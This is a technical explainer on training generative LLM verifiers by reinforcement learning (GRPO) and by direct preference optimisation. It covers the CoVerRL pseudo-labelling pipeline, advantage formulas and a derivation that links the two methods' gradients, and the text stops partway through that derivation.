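# Training generative LLM verifiers by reinforcement learning on correct and rejected answers, and when this matches direct preference optimisation

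## Generative verifiers, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation

A generative verifier is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer, then writes a judgement of the answer that ends in a verdict such as "correct" or "wrong". Developers can train one by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes verdicts and receives a reward for each right one. They can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The two methods have different origins and need different data, but they change the model's parameters in similar ways, and under some conditions the changes are identical.

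### What a verifier is for

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a study of verifiers for computer code, tests them for their two most common uses. The first is Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to the same question and the answer the verifier ranks highest becomes the output. The second is reinforcement learning, where the verifier's judgement can serve as the reward when no answer key or test suite exists. Selection only requires the best answer to be ranked first, so the study measures how often the verifier picks it. A training reward has to order the weaker answers sensibly as well, so the study also measures how closely the verifier's full ranking agrees with the true one.

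The older design, the discriminative verifier, is a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of text. It is trained on labelled answers with a loss that penalises low numbers for correct answers and high numbers for incorrect ones. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, describe such models as lightweight but narrow in the domains they cover. Generative verifiers produce text, so they can reason before they judge and leave a critique that a person can read. According to Venkatkrishna and colleagues, generative verifiers have spread quickly in the later training stages of models for mathematics and science, while most code verifiers still output numbers.

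A generative verifier can also produce a numerical score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) placed the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after a solution and used the model's probability of "Yes" as the score. One of their examples asks how much a man saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for taking both. The proposed solution took $10 as the full price of the pair, so it arrived at $8 for the two services instead of $16, and a saving of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked through the steps, marked the third as incorrect, recomputed the price of the bundle and ended with "No". Its probability of "Yes", averaged over several such written checks, was 0.0015. This single chosen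 example illustrates what each design produces but is not evidence of how they compare on average.

The wording of the verdict varies. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) instructed their model to check a solution step by step and finish with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier more abstractly, as a language model that maps a problem and a solution to 0 or 1. The notation below follows that definition, so the verdict v is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong".

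### Probability, log-odds and reward spread

A verifier judges a given answer "correct" with probability p, written p+ when the answer is correct and p- when the verifier ought to reject it. A good verifier has p+ near 1 and p- near 0. Assuming the model always writes either "correct" or "wrong", the probability of "wrong" is 1 − p.

The log-odds z carry the same information on a different scale:

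z = log(p / (1 − p)) = log p − log(1 − p)

If p = 0.8, the odds are four to one and the log-odds are z = log 4 = 1.39, using natural logarithms. If p = 0.5, z = 0, and if p = 0.2, z = −1.39. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back to probability. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so moving from p = 0.98 to p = 0.99 raises z from 3.89 to 4.60. They are also a difference between two log-probabilities, which is the kind of quantity DPO compares.

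The reward spread s is the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward. Suppose the answer is in fact correct, and the verifier earns 1 for the verdict "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The reward is then a biased coin flip, and

s = sqrt(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.8 this is sqrt(0.16) = 0.4. The spread peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, where the verdict hardly varies between samples. If the answer should be rejected, the two rewards swap and the formula for s stays the same.

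### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses the simplest form of the method. Each training example consists of a question, a candidate solution and a label of 0 or 1 for whether the solution matches the reference. A simple rule rewards the model when its judgement of the solution agrees with the label, and the model receives no reward for solving the question.

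To turn rewards into learning, most current systems use a policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for the model as a source of outputs). The recipe in words: sample some outputs, make those that did better than expected more likely, and make those that did worse less likely. For a question q, an answer y and a verdict v, the update follows

∇J = E[ A(v) · ∇ log π(v | q, y) ]

Here π(v | q, y) is the probability the model gives to the verdict v, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability fastest. A(v) is the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the verdict did. E is the average over verdicts sampled from the current model, which makes the method on-policy.

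Methods differ in how they compute the advantage. An older one, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced together with a mathematical language model, does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in that work, and scores each one against the others:

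A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A verifier's prompt contains both the question and the answer, so in the standard form a group is a set of verdicts on the same answer. Subtracting the expected reward makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts.

With 0/1 rewards the advantage takes only two values. Take a correct answer, and a group large enough for its averages to equal the true ones. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is s. A success, the verdict "correct", has advantage (1 − p)/s, and a failure has (0 − p)/s. Substituting sqrt(p(1 − p)) for s gives

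- success: sqrt((1 − p)/p)
- failure: −sqrt(p/(1 − p))

If an answer should be rejected, the verdict "wrong" counts as success, so p and 1 − p are swapped in both expressions. The values below are for a correct answer.

| p | Log-odds z | Reward spread s | Advantage of "correct" | Advantage of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.40 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
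| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −4.36 |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived these two values and interpreted GRPO as a contrastive loss with adaptive weights. The loss always gives more weight per sample to the rarer outcome, so it penalises each failure heavily when the model mostly succeeds and reinforces each success strongly when the model mostly fails.

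Successes and failures carry the same total amount of advantage, with opposite signs, even when one is rarer. Suppose that out of ten verdicts on a correct answer, eight are "correct" and two are "wrong". The eight successes carry 8 × 0.5 = 4 units of advantage, and the two failures carry 2 × (−2) = −4. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves for finite groups in general that the share of successes times their advantage equals the share of failures times the size of theirs, and that both equal s. In this example, s is 4/10 = 0.4.

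The policy gradient for 0/1 rewards therefore collapses to a simple shape, which *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives:

∇J = s · (average of ∇ log π over successes − average of ∇ log π over failures)

GRPO pushes the model towards verdicts that succeeded and away from verdicts that failed. Each side has equal total weight, and s sets the strength of the push. If every verdict in the group earns the same reward, the reward gives no gradient.

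In practice, GRPO also clips the update when the trained model's probabilities move too far from those of the model that produced the samples, and adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. Clipping has no effect if the model is updated only once after each round of sampling, as *DeepSeekMath* assumes in its analysis. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that the form "s times a success-minus-failure contrast" still holds with clipping, except that clipped scores replace the log-probabilities.

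### Direct preference optimisation

Human raters find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to grade either one. Researchers usually fitted a separate reward model to these comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that a single loss on the language model itself could replace both stages.

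Their derivation begins with the objective that the reinforcement-learning stage would have pursued: a high reward r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model π_ref. The best possible model for that objective has a known form. For a prompt x and an output o,

π(o | x) = π_ref(o | x) · exp(r(x, o)/β) / Z(x)

Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible output, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. For free text nobody can compute that sum exactly in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

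r(x, o) = β log( π(o | x) / π_ref(o | x) ) + β log Z(x)

and the unknown Z(x) is still there. The next step removes it. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers output w to output l is logistic(r(x, w) − r(x, l)). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both outputs answer the same prompt x, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can report. Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

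L = −E[ log logistic( β log(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)) ) ]

Write r̂(x, o) for β log(π(o | x)/π_ref(o | x)), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is then

∇L = −β E[ logistic(r̂(x, l) − r̂(x, w)) · (∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x)) ]

Training steps against this gradient, which has a minus sign in front, so the update follows the bracket on the right. The bracket is the log-probability gradient of the preferred output w minus that of the dispreferred output l, so the update pushes w up and l down. The logistic factor weights each pair. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and it shrinks as the model learns the pair. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. If training then raises the log-probability of w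 by 1 and lowers that of l by 1, the weight falls to logistic(−2) = 0.12 with β = 1, but only to 0.45 with β = 0.1. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

Z(x) cancels between two verdicts on the same answer because they share a prompt. A verifier's prompt includes the answer being judged, so Z generally doesn't cancel between verdicts on different answers. For example, let the reward be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, let β = 1, and let a be the reference model's probability of the right verdict. Z sums over the two possible verdicts, so Z = a·e + (1 − a). An answer that is easy to judge, with a = 0.8, has Z = 2.37, and a harder one, with a = 0.4, has Z = 1.69. Subtracting the rewards for verdicts on these two answers leaves an extra term, log 2.37 − log 1.69 ≈ 0.34, which the standard DPO loss omits.

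### Three kinds of contrast

Papers on verifiers use "contrastive" for at least three training schemes that use different pairs and prompts. The cable question, with its correct answer of $34 and wrong answer of $42, shows how they differ.

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to the solutions themselves. The prompt is the question alone, the $34 solution is the preferred output and the $42 solution is the dispreferred one. Training makes correct solutions more likely relative to incorrect ones, and the verifier then scores a new solution by its likelihood. Because the model only scores text this way and never produces a verdict, it is not a generative verifier in the sense used here. V and colleagues nevertheless list the method among generative verifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which shows how loosely the field uses both terms.

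A verdict pair contrasts two judgements of the same answer. The prompt contains the question and the $42 solution; "wrong" is the preferred output and "correct" the dispreferred one. In practice each output usually includes the reasoning that led to the verdict. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) sampled eight judgements per input, which yields at most four pairs of a right and a wrong one. Each input was itself a pair of answers, and the judgement named the better. For a baseline in *J4R* (2025), a larger model wrote 20 judgements per prompt, and the researchers used the true label to pair right ones with wrong ones. Some prompts yielded no pairs because their 20 judgements were all right or all wrong. GRPO likewise gets no learning signal from a group of judgements that are all right or all wrong. *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) still uses verdict pairs, training a judge with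 the standard DPO loss on preferred and dispreferred judgements of the same input, with β = 0.1. Z cancels in all of these cases because both outputs in a pair have the same prompt.

An answer pair consists of two answers to the same question, which we compare by how likely the verifier is to call each one "correct". Training should raise this likelihood for the $34 solution relative to the $42 solution. The simplest loss of this kind, used in *HSRM* (2026), trains a numerical scorer. It averages log(1 + e^(−d)) over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate for the same problem, where d is the correct candidate's score minus the incorrect one's. The loss doesn't compare correct candidates with each other, and it excludes problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect.

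*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers to train a generative model. The model judges each answer separately several times, writing a critique and then a score each time. A judgement of the chosen answer gets a higher reward the further its score is above the rejected answer's scores, and a judgement of the rejected answer gets a higher reward the further its score is below the chosen answer's scores. GRPO then normalises the rewards within each answer's group of judgements. The reward therefore depends on a comparison between the two answers, but the policy gradient still contrasts judgements of the same answer.

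A verifier can succeed on answer pairs but fail on verdict pairs. Suppose it accepts the correct answer with probability p+ = 0.95 and the wrong answer with probability p- = 0.80. It succeeds on the answer pair because it ranks the two answers in the right order, which is enough for Best-of-N selection. But it fails on the verdict pair for the wrong answer because it usually accepts that answer.

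### Where the two methods meet

*DeepSeekMath* puts RL and DPO in a common form. Both update the parameters by a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the gradient of an output's log-probability. The RL method GRPO samples outputs from the current model and takes the coefficient mainly from the advantage, while DPO in its usual form trains on a fixed set of pairs and takes the coefficient from the logistic weight.

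GRPO most closely resembles DPO in a local result from *MulFeRL* (2026). When the model has just produced its samples, and ignoring clipping and regularisation, the GRPO gradient on a group of successes and failures is a positive multiple of the average success gradient minus the average failure gradient. Replacing these averages with the gradients for one preferred and one dispreferred output gives the bracketed term in the DPO gradient. The result covers successes and failures under the same prompt, as in a verdict pair. Pan and colleagues go further, arguing that GRPO on balanced sets of correct and rejected answers has the form of DPO on an answer pair, where the prompts differ.

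## How correct and rejected answers are collected, labelled and paired

Pan and colleagues' argument starts from two sets of answers, one the verifier should accept and one it should reject. A language model first writes several answers to each question, and some procedure labels them correct or incorrect. The developer then chooses which answers the verifier will judge, and each chosen answer gets a target verdict, which the verifier is rewarded for giving. Labelling needs the most care, because a wrong label rewards the verifier for the wrong verdict.

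### Where the labels come from

The simplest source of labels is an answer key, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. After labelling, the researchers discard solutions that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer. They also drop every question the model got wrong in all its attempts, because they consider such questions beyond its ability and of little use for training the verifier. From the remainder they draw solutions spread over many questions, half correct and half incorrect. Without this even split, the mix would drift during training from mostly incorrect solutions to mostly correct ones.

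For code, a test suite can replace the answer key. Hosseini and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed all its test cases, so a program with a bug that no test triggers would count as correct. With an answer key, a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out also counts as correct, although a verifier that checks every step should reject it.

Labels can also be a by-product of other training. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained a model by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, which already requires checking each solution. They reused the solutions and their rewards as labelled examples to train the same model as a verifier. They trained it to imitate the correct "Yes" or "No" without rewarding its verdicts, but the same data could be used for either RL or DPO.

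If there is no answer key or test suite, developers can have the model answer the same question many times and label the most common final answer as correct. This is called a pseudo-label because it is inferred without ground truth. The method needs short answers that a program can compare. Hosseini and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to code generation, where two correct programs seldom have the same text.

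Majority voting fails when the model repeats the same mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply as questions get harder. Training on a wrong majority answer can also reinforce the error, because the model then gives that answer more often and the next vote favours it even more.

Several 2026 methods for training the model that writes the answers use the majority answer as a pseudo-label only selectively. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts it only if the votes are concentrated on it and it is well ahead of its rivals. When the majority is weak, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has the verifier check the most common answers, and skips the question if none is convincing. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) acquires true labels for some questions, uses pseudo-labels for others, with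 less weight when they seem less reliable, and drops the rest. A test based only on vote counts can't catch a mistake that nearly all the sampled answers share.

### CoVerRL's pipeline

CoVerRL, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, tries to catch such shared mistakes by having the verifier read the solutions. A single model writes the solutions and judges them, and training uses no answer key. Each question goes through five steps:

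1. The model writes 32 solutions. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The program draws up to 8 of the solutions with that answer at random, and the model writes one verdict on each.
3. The question stays in training only if more than half of these verdicts are "correct".
4. The least frequent of the other answers becomes the negative. The model judges one solution with this answer repeatedly, until both sides have the same number of verdicts.
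5. The verdict "correct" earns a reward of 1 on the majority side, and the verdict "wrong" earns 1 on the negative side.

A correctly formatted output earns one more point, regardless of its verdict. If all outputs in a group have the right format, this point cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. After each verdict of "wrong", the model also writes six revised solutions, which are used to train it to correct itself.

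As an invented example, suppose that 18 of the 32 solutions to the cable question from the previous section give the correct answer, $34. Nine give $42, four give $30 because they omit the discount, and one gives $44 because it leaves out Netflix. The majority answer is $34, and the model judges eight of those 18 solutions. Six verdicts are "correct", which is more than half, so the question stays. The $44 solution becomes the negative, and the model judges it eight times.

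| | Eight solutions answering $34 | One solution answering $44 |
|---|---|---|
| Target verdict | "correct" | "wrong" |
| Verdicts written | 6 "correct", 2 "wrong" | 5 "wrong", 3 "correct" |
| Mean reward | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Reward spread s | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Advantage of a verdict that matches the target | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Advantage of a verdict that misses it | −1.73 | −1.29 |

The update makes the verifier more likely to output "correct" for the $34 solutions and "wrong" for the $44 solution. Training on this question does not use the 13 solutions that answered $42 or $30.

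The reward depends only on the final verdict, not on the reasoning before it. In one sample output from Pan and colleagues, the question asks for the angle between two lines, which is 90 degrees. The solution drops a minus sign, calculates about 114.8 degrees and then reports 120. The verifier makes the same mistake, points out that 120 doesn't match the calculation, and ends with "The answer is wrong". That verdict would earn the full reward, although the verifier missed the original mistake.

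### What the filter removes

Pan and colleagues tracked the filter in step 3 while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. In the first 50 training steps, the filter removed about 22% of the questions whose majority answer was wrong, and after step 100 it removed nearly 50%. Throughout training, it also removed about 5% of the questions whose majority answer was right.

As a rough illustration, suppose the majority answer is right for 70 of 100 questions. The early filter keeps 66.5 of the right answers and 23.4 of the wrong ones, so 74% of the remaining labels are right. The later, trained filter also keeps 66.5 of the right answers but only 15 of the wrong ones, which raises the share to 82%, though half of the wrong answers still get through.

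Pan and colleagues compared the verifier's filter in CoVerRL with a cruder rule that drops questions whose majority answer has less than 10% or 20% of the votes. The cruder rule improved the labels early on, but its advantage faded as the model's answers became more uniform and almost every majority answer passed the threshold. After 100 steps, the verifier still removed about 40% of the wrong majority answers that had more than 20% of the votes. Without the filter, the model's first-attempt accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.1% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 32.9% to 29.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

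The filter leaves the verifier with the least training on the correct answers it most often rejects, a side effect that Pan and colleagues don't discuss. The verdicts that decide whether a question stays are also the positive half of the verifier's training data, so every surviving positive group has a mean reward above one half. If the verifier accepts solutions with the right answer only half the time, the chance that at least five of eight verdicts are "correct" is 0.36, so about two thirds of such questions drop out. The negative half of the data is not filtered this way.

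### Grouping verdicts by final answer

Each of the eight positive verdicts is on a different solution, so each has its own prompt. Standard GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so it would put each verdict in its own group, where its reward would equal the group mean and its advantage would be zero. Pan and colleagues instead put all eight in one group because the solutions share a final answer, and call this answer-anchored GRPO. The negative verdicts are all on the same solution, so they form an ordinary one-prompt group.

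Pooling changes how much each solution counts. Suppose the verifier accepts four clearly written solutions with probability 0.95 and four terse ones with probability 0.5. If each solution had its own large group, GRPO would compare each verdict with that solution's mean, 0.95 or 0.5. In a pooled group, it compares every verdict with the overall mean, 0.725. Subtracting a different mean doesn't change the average update.

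The division by the standard deviation does have an effect. For a solution that the verifier accepts with probability p, the expected update is

∇p / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

One-prompt groups divide by 0.22 for a clear solution and 0.50 for a terse one, while the pooled group divides by 0.45 for both. Pooling therefore halves the weight of solutions that the verifier already accepts easily and slightly raises the weight of harder ones. This effect follows from the advantage formula, but it doesn't appear in the derivation by Pan and colleagues. They treat the positive set as repeated verdicts on a single input, so their derivation describes a slightly simpler algorithm than the one they ran.

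To test the grouping, Pan and colleagues replaced it with the standard kind, choosing one majority solution at random and sampling all the positive verdicts on it. First-attempt accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points across four benchmarks, and accuracy after self-correction fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The replacement also reduced the number of different correct solutions the verifier saw per question from as many as eight to one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grouping from the effect of variety. Pan and colleagues attribute the original method's advantage to the variety.

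### How accurate the rewards are

After training, Pan and colleagues used the true answers to check how often the verification rewards had been right. Average accuracy was 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.95 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These averages combine two kinds of label with different error rates. A positive label is wrong whenever the majority answer is wrong, but a negative label is wrong only if the rarest answer happens to be the true one, so negative labels are usually right even when the majority is mistaken. The overall accuracy is the mean of the two accuracies because each kind of label supplies half of the verdicts. If every negative label were right, the positive labels would be right 80%, 90% and 74% of the time for the three models. Any errors among the negative labels would mean that the positive labels were more accurate than this. In the worst case,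 then, Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for accepting a wrong answer in about a quarter of its positive examples.

Each training step also produces fewer verdicts than the design allows. With 64 questions and up to 16 verdicts on each, a step could yield 1,024, but the averages were 536 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 434 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 399 for Qwen2.5-7B. The filter explains only part of this shortfall. CoVerRL trains on 16 of the 32 solutions for each question it keeps, so the reported solution counts imply that about 50, 50 and 58 of the 64 questions passed the filter, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B had the most questions left but the fewest verdicts, probably because it often gave the same answer in all 32 solutions, which left no other answer to serve as the negative.

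### Easy and hard negatives

An incorrect answer is an easy negative if the verifier already rejects it and a hard negative if the verifier often accepts it. Easy negatives waste samples under GRPO, because a group of verdicts with identical rewards gives no gradient. With eight verdicts per group, a verifier that accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.02 will reject it all eight times in 85% of groups. At a probability of 0.4, this happens in less than 2% of groups.

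That favours hard negatives, but they are risky with pseudo-labels. When the majority answer is wrong, the correct one is among the others, and a popular runner-up is a more plausible candidate than an answer that appeared once. Using the runner-up as a negative could then teach the verifier to reject a correct solution. CoVerRL reduces this risk by using the least frequent answer instead, though this probably makes the negatives easier. On very hard questions, even the rarest answer may be correct.

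The rule made little difference in practice. Pan and colleagues replaced it with a random choice among the non-majority solutions, which picks common mistakes more often, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base again. The table gives accuracy in percent on the first attempt and after self-correction. AMC and AIME24 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | First attempt, least frequent negative | First attempt, random negative | After correction, least frequent negative | After correction, random negative |
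|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| AMC | 36.0 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| AIME24 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.9 | 31.0 | 33.6 | 32.1 |

Random negatives gave higher scores on AMC and lower scores on AIME24 and GPQA-Diamond. The largest gap, 2.3 points on AIME24, is smaller than the value of one of that test's 30 problems, about 3.3 points. Pan and colleagues call the two versions comparable.

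An answer key or test suite removes the risk of mistaking a correct answer for a negative, so developers can use every incorrect solution. Hosseini and colleagues built their DPO pairs by combining each correct solution with each incorrect one, so ten correct and six incorrect solutions to a question would give up to 60 pairs. CoVerRL uses a single negative per question. Pan and colleagues list this as a limitation in the July 2026 version of their paper, because keeping the numbers of positives and negatives equal leaves many incorrect solutions unused and may expose the verifier to fewer kinds of mistake.

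### New answers or a stored set

A verifier's training can be on-policy in its verdicts and, separately, in the answers it judges. The policy gradient requires verdicts from the current model, but the answers are part of the prompt and can come from any model at any time. The source of the answers determines which mistakes the verifier learns to recognise.

In CoVerRL and *Learning to Self-Verify*, the current model writes new answers at every step, so the negatives change as the model improves. Hosseini and colleagues collected theirs in stages. They sampled 16 solutions per question, retrained the generator on the correct ones, and repeated this until they had three rounds of solutions. They trained the verifier on all three rounds. For comparison, they drew 48 solutions per question from a single early generator. The staged version gave better results for the same number of samples, which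 they attribute partly to more challenging negatives from the later generators. But it also produced a better generator, so the gain doesn't come from the verifier's data alone.

They also tried using the verifier during collection, as CoVerRL does. In each round they sampled 64 programs per question, checked them against the tests and kept the eight correct ones that the verifier scored highest. This brought no substantial gain. CoVerRL's verifier removes wrong labels, but here the tests had already supplied reliable labels, so the verifier could only choose among programs that had passed.

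Sareen and colleagues compared new and stored answers more directly. They trained a joint verifier on solutions as the RL run produced them, and a separate verifier afterwards on the log of the same run. The two were about equally accurate. But such a log contains answers from every stage of training, so the result may not apply to a set of answers drawn from one frozen model.

They also tested the joint verifier on answers from the base model, which solved only 34.1% of MATH500 problems on the first try, compared with 58.6% after training. Weighting the base model's votes by the verifier's scores was about 5% more accurate than a plain majority vote. The verifier was therefore still useful for the weaker base model, even though it was trained on answers from a model that was improving.

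## The gradient for a single answer, and its match with DPO on two verdicts

A verifier judging a single answer can give only two verdicts, and their probabilities add up to one, so making "correct" more likely makes "wrong" less likely by the same amount. The gradients of two training methods that favour the right verdict can therefore differ only in scale. The scale factor is the reward spread s for GRPO and β/2 for DPO at the start of training, where β is the constant in the DPO loss.

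The derivations below treat the verdict as the verifier's whole output, with no reasoning before it.

### GRPO on a correct answer

Take the $34 solution to the cable question, which is correct. The verifier says "correct" with probability p and earns a reward of 1 when it does. In a large group, this verdict has advantage (1 − p)/s and the verdict "wrong" has advantage −p/s. The expected update averages over the two verdicts, weighting each by its probability:

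∇J = p · ((1 − p)/s) · ∇ log p + (1 − p) · (−p/s) · ∇ log(1 − p)

Both terms contain the factor p(1 − p)/s, which comes out in front:

∇J = (p(1 − p)/s) · (∇ log p − ∇ log(1 − p))

Since s² = p(1 − p), the factor is simply s:

∇J = s · (∇ log p − ∇ log(1 − p))

The bracket is the gradient of log p − log(1 − p), which is the definition of the log-odds z. So

**∇J = s · ∇z**

The update is easy to check numerically if z is the verifier's only adjustable parameter, so that ∇z = 1. As z increases, log p rises at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. At p = 0.8, the verdict "correct" contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the update, and the verdict "wrong" contributes 0.2 × (−2) × (−0.8) = 0.32. The total is 0.40, which equals s.

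Failures make up a fifth of the verdicts but contribute four fifths of this update. The total advantages of successes and failures are equal in size, but the log-probability of a rarer verdict changes more with z. In general, failures contribute a fraction p of the update.

Pan and colleagues arrive at a slightly different expression, 2s · ∇ log p. They get it by replacing ∇ log(1 − p) with −∇ log p, which is exact only at p = 0.5. The exact relation, which they also give, is

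∇ log(1 − p) = −(p/(1 − p)) · ∇ log p

For a single correct answer, the replacement keeps the direction of the update, because ∇ log p = (1 − p) · ∇z points the same way as ∇z. But it multiplies the length by 2(1 − p), which gives 40% of the true length at p = 0.8 and 10% at p = 0.95. The wrong length does little harm with one answer, but with a second answer it can change the direction of the combined update.

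### GRPO on an answer to be rejected

For the $42 solution, which is incorrect, the verdict "wrong" earns the reward. The verifier now succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the spread s stays the same. The verdict "wrong" has advantage p/s and the verdict "correct" has advantage −(1 − p)/s:

∇J = (1 − p) · (p/s) · ∇ log(1 − p) + p · (−(1 − p)/s) · ∇ log p

Taking out the common factor as before gives

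∇J = s · (∇ log(1 − p) − ∇ log p) = **−s · ∇z**

For an incorrect answer, the update lowers the log-odds of "correct" as strongly as it would raise them for a correct answer with the same p. The strength is also the same whether the verifier is usually right or usually wrong. For example, s = 0.4 whether the verifier accepts the $42 solution 80% of the time or 20% of the time. The GRPO update is strongest when the verifier accepts an answer about half the time, and it is weak when the verifier accepts an incorrect answer nearly every time.

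### What the update maximises

The probability and the log-odds have related gradients, ∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇z. Dividing by s gives another way to write the result for a correct answer:

s · ∇z = ∇p / s

Without the division by s, the update would be ∇p, the plain policy gradient, which raises the expected reward. With the division, GRPO follows the gradient of a different function of p, which *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) identifies as an arcsine transform of the success probability. This function can be written 2 arcsin(√p), and its derivative with respect to p is 1/s.

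This function always increases with p, so a higher success probability still scores better under GRPO. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the same is true for groups of finite size. But the function changes how much a gain on one prompt counts relative to a gain on another. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.59 and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 add the same amount to the expected reward. On the arcsine scale, the second gain is 2.4 times as large as the first. On the log-odds scale, which DPO increases at the start of training, it is 6.6 times as large.

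### What the derivation assumes

**A large group.** The derivation uses the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards, while a real group only estimates them. For a bare verdict, this has a simple effect. Every success in the group is the same text, so all successes have the same gradient, and so do all failures. If k of G verdicts on a correct answer are "correct", the group's update is exactly

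(√(k(G − k)) / G) · ∇z

A small group can therefore change only the length of the update, and never points it in the wrong direction. When the model writes whole solutions instead, each correct solution has its own gradient, so small groups also make the direction noisy.

The formula is a special case of an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for any 0/1 reward. They also average it over random groups and find that the expected length is roughly

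s · (1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)))

The approximation is good for moderate p and poor near 0 and 1, where many groups are unanimous and give no update. With a group of eight samples, the exact gradient is 93% of the large-group gradient at p = 0.5, 84% at p = 0.8 and 54% at p = 0.95. Reaching 95% of the large-group gradient takes 11 samples at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.95. CoVerRL judges each negative at most eight times, so its updates on negatives that the verifier already rejects reliably are about half as strong as the formula predicts.

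For a bare verdict, p is one of the model's output probabilities, so a developer could compute s · ∇z without sampling any verdicts. Sampling becomes necessary when the verifier reasons first, because p is then an average over all the reasoning it might write.

Clipping never affects the first update after sampling. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CoVerRL collects about 2,467 samples per round and takes gradient steps on batches of 256. That implies about ten steps per round, and clipping can affect all but the first.

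With clipping, CoVerRL stops reinforcing a success once its probability has grown by 28%, and stops penalising a failure once its probability has shrunk by 20%. Suppose the verifier gives a bare verdict, and its probability of success on a correct answer starts at p = 0.8. That probability can grow by at most 25%, to 1, so it never reaches its limit. The probability of failure starts at 0.2 and reaches its limit at 0.16. Once p has risen past 0.84, only successes contribute to the gradient.

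**No penalty for leaving the reference model.** This assumption costs nothing at the start of training. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write GRPO's penalty on an output as

u − log u − 1

where u is the reference model's probability of the output divided by the trained model's. The slope of this expression with respect to u is 1 − 1/u, which is zero at u = 1. When the two models are equal, the penalty has no gradient. That is also the moment at which the comparison with DPO is simplest.

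### DPO on a pair of verdicts

The following is an original derivation from the DPO loss, not a published result. Take the correct answer again and form a verdict pair, with "correct" as the preferred output and "wrong" as the dispreferred one. Write p_ref and z_ref for the reference model's probability and log-odds of "correct". The DPO loss applies the logistic function to the difference between the two implicit rewards:

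β · (log p − log p_ref) − β · (log(1 − p) − log(1 − p_ref))

Grouping the terms of each model turns this into a difference of log-odds:

β · (z − z_ref)

The loss for the pair is therefore

L = −log logistic(β(z − z_ref))

and the update is

−∇L = β · logistic(−β(z − z_ref)) · ∇z

While the model still equals its reference, z = z_ref and the logistic factor is 0.5. So

**−∇L = (β/2) · ∇z**

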